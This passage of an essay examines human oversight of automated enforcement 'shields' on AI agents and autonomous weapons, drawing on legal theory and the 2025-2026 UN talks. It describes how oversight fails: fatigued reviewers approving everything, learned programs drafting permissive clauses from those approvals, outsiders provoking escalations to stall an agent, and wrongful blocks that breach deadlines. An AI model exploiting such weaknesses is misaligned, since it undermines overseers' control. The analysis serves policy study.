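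These measures protect the channel between the agent and the reviewer, but a reviewer may still approve without reading. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a person's evaluation "remains outside the architecture". Recording the reviewer's name may encourage care, or it may just identify someone to blame. When there are too many escalations to review properly, reducing the agent's authority is safer than letting a tired reviewer approve everything, but it lets outsiders stop a competitor's agent by provoking escalations.

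Blycha and colleagues expect the system to learn from the responsible person's past decisions. The learned program could deny actions or ask for more approvals, but never permit something the contract forbids. If the person regularly approved some type of action, the program could propose a new clause allowing it. But repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than agreement, as the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggest. If a tired official approves forty robot lawnmowers in a row, the program might propose a clause that admits all lawnmowers, and a second tired approval would put it into force. Blycha and colleagues have not yet tested the architecture, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

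### Blocking can break the law too

Most designers would have the shield block the action while a referral waits for an answer. This is a good default for prohibitions such as distinction and the park bylaw, because a machine cannot breach them by waiting.

When a rule requires an action, blocking that action may itself break the rule. Another of Garg and colleagues' example policies requires a hospital to answer a patient's request for her own records at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days at most. If the shield holds every reply until a person has checked it, and the queue takes 31 days, the hospital breaks the rule. Devitt describes an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat and could help, but might reveal its own position by doing so. A commander who planned the mission would have to answer for the vessel's inaction as well as its actions.

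Blycha and colleagues point out that wrongly restricting an agent can also put its owner in breach of contract, for example if the shield delays a payment past its deadline. They therefore want both parties to the contract to agree on how far the learned program may restrict the agent.

The cost calculation can include these duties. If no answer can arrive in time, a shield that puts a wrong permission at 100 and a wrong block at B should block only when:

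p > B / (100 + B)

For groceries, the harm from a wrong block (B) is 10 and the threshold is about 0.09. For an ambulance, B might be 400, which raises the threshold to 0.8, so the gate should usually open. If the harm to the patient from waiting for an official would be 90, a referral is not worth making at any value of p.

Each type of referral therefore needs a deadline, and a default if nobody answers in time. Someone has to choose both before the ambulance arrives, and that person then decides part of what the council meant to leave to the official.

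## Which decisions should stay with people

Whoever chooses the default for an unanswered referral makes one of several decisions that people often lump together as "human control". For the strike on the railway station, there are at least five:

1. Choosing the specification, which means deciding what formula, if any, will stand for "excessive".
2. Setting thresholds and weights, such as how certain the labels must be and how much harm a given advantage can outweigh.
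3. Judging an unforeseen case. Perhaps the troop train also carries the attacker's own captured soldiers, whom the Protocol's proportionality test does not mention because they are not civilians.
4. Departing from the rule when following it would defeat its purpose.
5. Answering for the result.

Some reasons for keeping these decisions with people concern accuracy. They weaken as systems improve, and would disappear if software always reached the same verdict as the best available panel of judges and officers. Other reasons would remain even then, because they concern authority, meaning who is entitled to decide and who has to answer for the decision. Most of the five decisions involve both kinds of reason.

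| Decision | What depends on accuracy | What depends on authority |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the specification | Whether the formula gives the right result in cases with known answers | Which reading to adopt if the law allows several |
| Setting thresholds and weights | How many people a robot will injure at 6 km/h | How much delay to accept for one injury fewer |
| Judging an unforeseen case | Noticing that the case is new | Adding an answer to the norm |
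| Departing from the rule | Noticing that the result is foolish | Permission to disobey the rule |
| Answering for the result | Finding out what happened | Paying, losing office or going to prison |

People don't always have the power to depart from a rule either. Aristotle gave that power to judges, but Schauer would deny it to many officials, so a council that forbids a robot to make its own exceptions may be treating it much like a junior park keeper. Nobody may depart from the law of war's principle of distinction. A commander may not attack a hospital's patients, even if she thinks doing so would end the war sooner. She may refuse a lawful strike without breaking the law of war, because it never requires an attack, although her superiors might.

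### Arguing with the decision

Laurence Diver, a member of Hildebrandt's research group on how legal protection changes when software applies the law, argues in *Computational Legalism and the Affordance of Delay in Law* (2020) that written law protects people partly because it works slowly. A person who reads a bylaw has time to interpret it differently, ask a lawyer or persuade the park keeper before facing the consequences. A shield leaves no such time, because the robot stops as soon as the program returns a value.

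Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already lets people affected by certain fully automated decisions ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. To contest a decision, they also need to know the reasons for it. In *ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that a home secretary who set a murderer's minimum term above the judges' recommendation had to explain why. Without the reasons, the prisoner could not tell whether he had grounds for a challenge.

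Legal challenges change what a norm means as well as catching mistakes, so they would still be useful even if software made no mistakes. A robot's owner who argues before a magistrate that a slow box on wheels is not a vehicle may lose, yet her argument may persuade a later court. If software just predicts what the courts would decide, no court hears that argument.

A defender of automation can reply that few people ever get this protection. The mother whose video Universal Music had taken down waited eight years for the appeals court's ruling. A shield could reconsider a case in seconds, and the council could let anyone test the shield on variations, such as the same robot without a lid. People also have no clear advantage in giving reasons, since a judge can write a persuasive opinion for a conclusion she reached on other grounds. These are good arguments for easy appeals and public testing,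 but they don't settle who may change the norm after hearing a good argument.

The objection that people cannot contest automated decisions is much weaker in war. The twelve people in the ticket hall cannot contest the decision before the bomb falls, whether a commander or a program weighed their lives. Survivors can contest it only at an inquiry, which needs records and someone to question.

### Who answers for a strike

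The UN talks on autonomous weapons have focused more on responsibility. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists possible points of agreement, starting with the principle that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed draft wording under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It added that people can be meaningfully responsible only for weapons they meaningfully control.

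Human control matters in criminal law because guilt can depend on what a person knew. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launches it knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Suppose a shield reports a ratio of 1.4 against a limit of 2, the commander trusts it, and the scores turn out to be badly wrong. She probably lacked the knowledge that the crime requires. The programmer did not launch the attack, and a court cannot punish the program. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it is unethical to use an autonomous weapon if nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does.

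But people are often held responsible for decisions they did not make. Ministers resign over their officials' mistakes, and employers pay for accidents their drivers cause. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation where appropriate. A legislature could also make it an offence to launch a weapon without good grounds for trusting its shield. The argument from responsibility proves that some person must answer for what happens, with enough information and control for blame to be fair, but not that she must decide every case herself.

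### Machines without fear or anger

Arkin built the ethical governor because he thought robots might eventually respect the law of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. It can also combine information from more sensors and report violations it observes, including those by soldiers on its own side.

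His evidence about soldiers came largely from a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

Arkin also discussed the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computers recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported it descending towards them, as they would have expected of an attacker. People can also trust a machine that is wrong. In 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both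 airmen.

Outside warfare, human judgment can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that a Colombian seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Software could eliminate the gap by applying one test to everyone, but nobody would know whether the right rate was nearer 5% or 88%. If the test were too harsh, the applicants it wrongly rejected would have no chance of being assigned a more lenient judge.

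Software has a clearer advantage when later events show who was right. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) examined New York judges' decisions about whom to release before trial, and estimated that an algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. Courts can record whether a defendant turns up, but no later event shows whether twelve deaths were "excessive", so nobody can score commanders and software on that judgment in the same way.

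The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) disputes the promise of more humane weapons, citing "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" in today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts. That devastation is a fair reason to be wary of marketing claims, but it is a weak test of Arkin's claim, because people chose many of those targets and set the limits on civilian deaths. Arkin made no prediction about armies that program their machines to be permissive. In 2013, he supported a moratorium until robots could meet his standard, but not a ban.

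A better reply accepts much of what Arkin says about soldiers and uses the machine only as a veto. Suppose soldiers would fire unlawfully in 5 out of 1,000 encounters and an autonomous weapon would do so in 2. If a shield on the soldiers' weapons blocked 90% of their unlawful shots, the soldiers' rate would fall to 0.5 per 1,000, below that of the autonomous weapon. Anger does not affect the shield's camera, so the shield should block many of the shots that anger causes, though it may misclassify a stick as a rifle, as a soldier might. A drone crew far from the front also has little reason to fear for its own safety. The military objection is that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its crew, which makes a weapon that must wait for a person useless.

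Replacing soldiers with AI agents also removes people who might refuse to shoot. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described an enemy soldier running along a trench while holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot, because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow creature". The man was a lawful target, so a shield that enforced the law perfectly would have permitted the shot.

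### Five men for a patrol

Arguments for leaving hard cases to people often appeal to "discretion". Ronald Dworkin pointed out in *The Model of Rules* (1967) that the word has several meanings. A sergeant told to choose his five most experienced men has to use judgment, because experience is hard to measure, but his orders contain a standard and he can get the answer wrong. A sergeant told to pick any five men has a free choice. An umpire has discretion in a third sense if nobody can overrule his decision, even when he misjudged whether the runner reached the base before the ball.

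Hart thought that judges facing an unsettled case are partly free to choose the outcome. In the postscript to *The Concept of Law* (1994), he wrote that they should give general reasons for their choice but are still making new law. If he is right, software that decides a delivery robot is a vehicle is also making law. Its decision can't be judged for accuracy, because existing law gave no answer, so the issue is who gave the software that power.

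Dworkin denied that judges have this freedom. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the New York court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin held that such principles are part of the law and bind judges, so even hard cases generally have right answers. In *Hard Cases* (1975), he imagined a judge called Hercules, whose superhuman skill, learning and patience would let him find those answers.

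On Dworkin's view, the reason to reserve hard cases for people is mainly accuracy. If a program came closer than any human judge to Hercules, Dworkin's imagined ideal judge, refusing to use it would mean accepting more wrong judgments. A follower of Dworkin who still objected would have to argue that software cannot reason well about moral principles, and better software might refute that.

Even then, someone would still need the authority to settle disagreements. Dworkin accepted that lawyers can reasonably disagree about a right answer and that nobody may be able to demonstrate it. Two programs built on different moral theories could each be presented as Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, and the town would need someone to choose between them or to have the last word, as the umpire does. That role is smaller than the one Hart gives judges, but better software would not automatically fill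 it.

Hart's view also does not require that humans always fill this role. A legislature could delegate lawmaking power to a program, as it already does to ministers. The program might gain authority through such a vote, but not by being more accurate.

Proportionality seems closer to Hart's picture, because the law accepts that reasonable commanders can reach different conclusions. Dworkin could answer that this range of conclusions limits only what courts will punish, and that each commander must still look for the best answer within it. The word "discretion" is also ambiguous in diplomacy. *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes a 2023 call by the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president for a ban on machines with the "power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". A missile that identifies tanks uses the kind of judgment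 needed to pick experienced men. A weapon that settles the meaning of "excessive" for itself has a much freer choice, and a treaty that used the word "discretion" would need to specify which of these weapons it covered.

### Judging before the facts are in

Under the law of war, whether people have decided on an attack by choosing a shield's thresholds depends on what they knew when they chose them. The ICRC (2025) holds that commanders and combatants must themselves determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful. Machines may perform technical tasks, but a person must judge in context whether an object is a military objective. An engineer who sets the required certainty to 0.95 in January decides how much risk of error is acceptable in general, but she cannot judge a strike on a station in June when she does not know that the station exists.

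A commander who activates the weapon in June is in a better position, but she may still not know what it will hit. The ICRC points out that users of autonomous weapons do not choose the specific person or object that triggers a strike, and probably will not know exactly when or where the strike will happen. Her judgment can apply to the strike only if the facts it depends on are still true when the weapon fires.

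An example in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Suppose that a bus carrying troops has a 10% chance of going back to civilian use in each hour. If a commander approves it as a target at noon, the chance that it is still carrying troops at six is:

0.9⁶ = 0.53

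Whether a bus is a military target can change with its passengers, so the shield would need new evidence about them, which a camera that sees only the bus cannot supply. A tank remains a military object, though its crew may surrender. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. According to the ICRC, armies already use most autonomous weapons this way, usually where no civilians are present and with an operator who can intervene.

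Advance judgment can satisfy the law when the target type is stable and the commander limits the area and time tightly enough to foresee the possible strikes. Devitt's advance directives could record those limits. They do not help set a threshold for "excessive", because that depends partly on who is in the ticket hall that evening.

### What governments require

The United States regulates the design of autonomous weapons more than each decision to fire. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive sets no fixed level of judgment and does not require a person to approve each target.

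In a paper submitted to the UN talks in 2018, the United States gave a sensible reason for preferring "judgment" to "control". An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every recommended strike controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. The drawback of this flexibility is that "appropriate" is itself a standard, and the department that wants the weapon applies it.

In a working paper, the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or that use target profiles representing people. It doubts that armies could realistically use such weapons without a significant risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also ban unpredictable systems and limit the duration, area and scale of use for the rest. Under these rules, no autonomous weapon could rely on a shield to separate fighters from civilians, however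 accurate the shield became. A person would have to make any decision to attack people, though a shield could still veto the attack.

Negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but diplomats had not settled what that meant in practice. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked, among other things, which factors should determine the amount and timing of human judgment.

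In early September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted by consensus a final report that now includes the phrase "control and human judgment". According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires both. But Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those cuts matter most for accountability for the result, because an investigator cannot usefully question a commander about a strike that nobody can reconstruct.

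States also disagree about what the agreed words require. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from a preparatory meeting, Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance but wants each state to choose its form. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It also read the text as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person authorised beforehand. On Turkey's reading, thresholds set before a mission might be enough, whereas the ICRC's position would still require someone to judge the attack in its context.

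On 21 November, at the review conference that followed, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

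Three days later, ICRC president Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council in *No weapon, technology or method of war* that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control. For now, states remain bound by the existing law of war, which has no separate rule on how much a person must decide before an autonomous weapon fires. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding.
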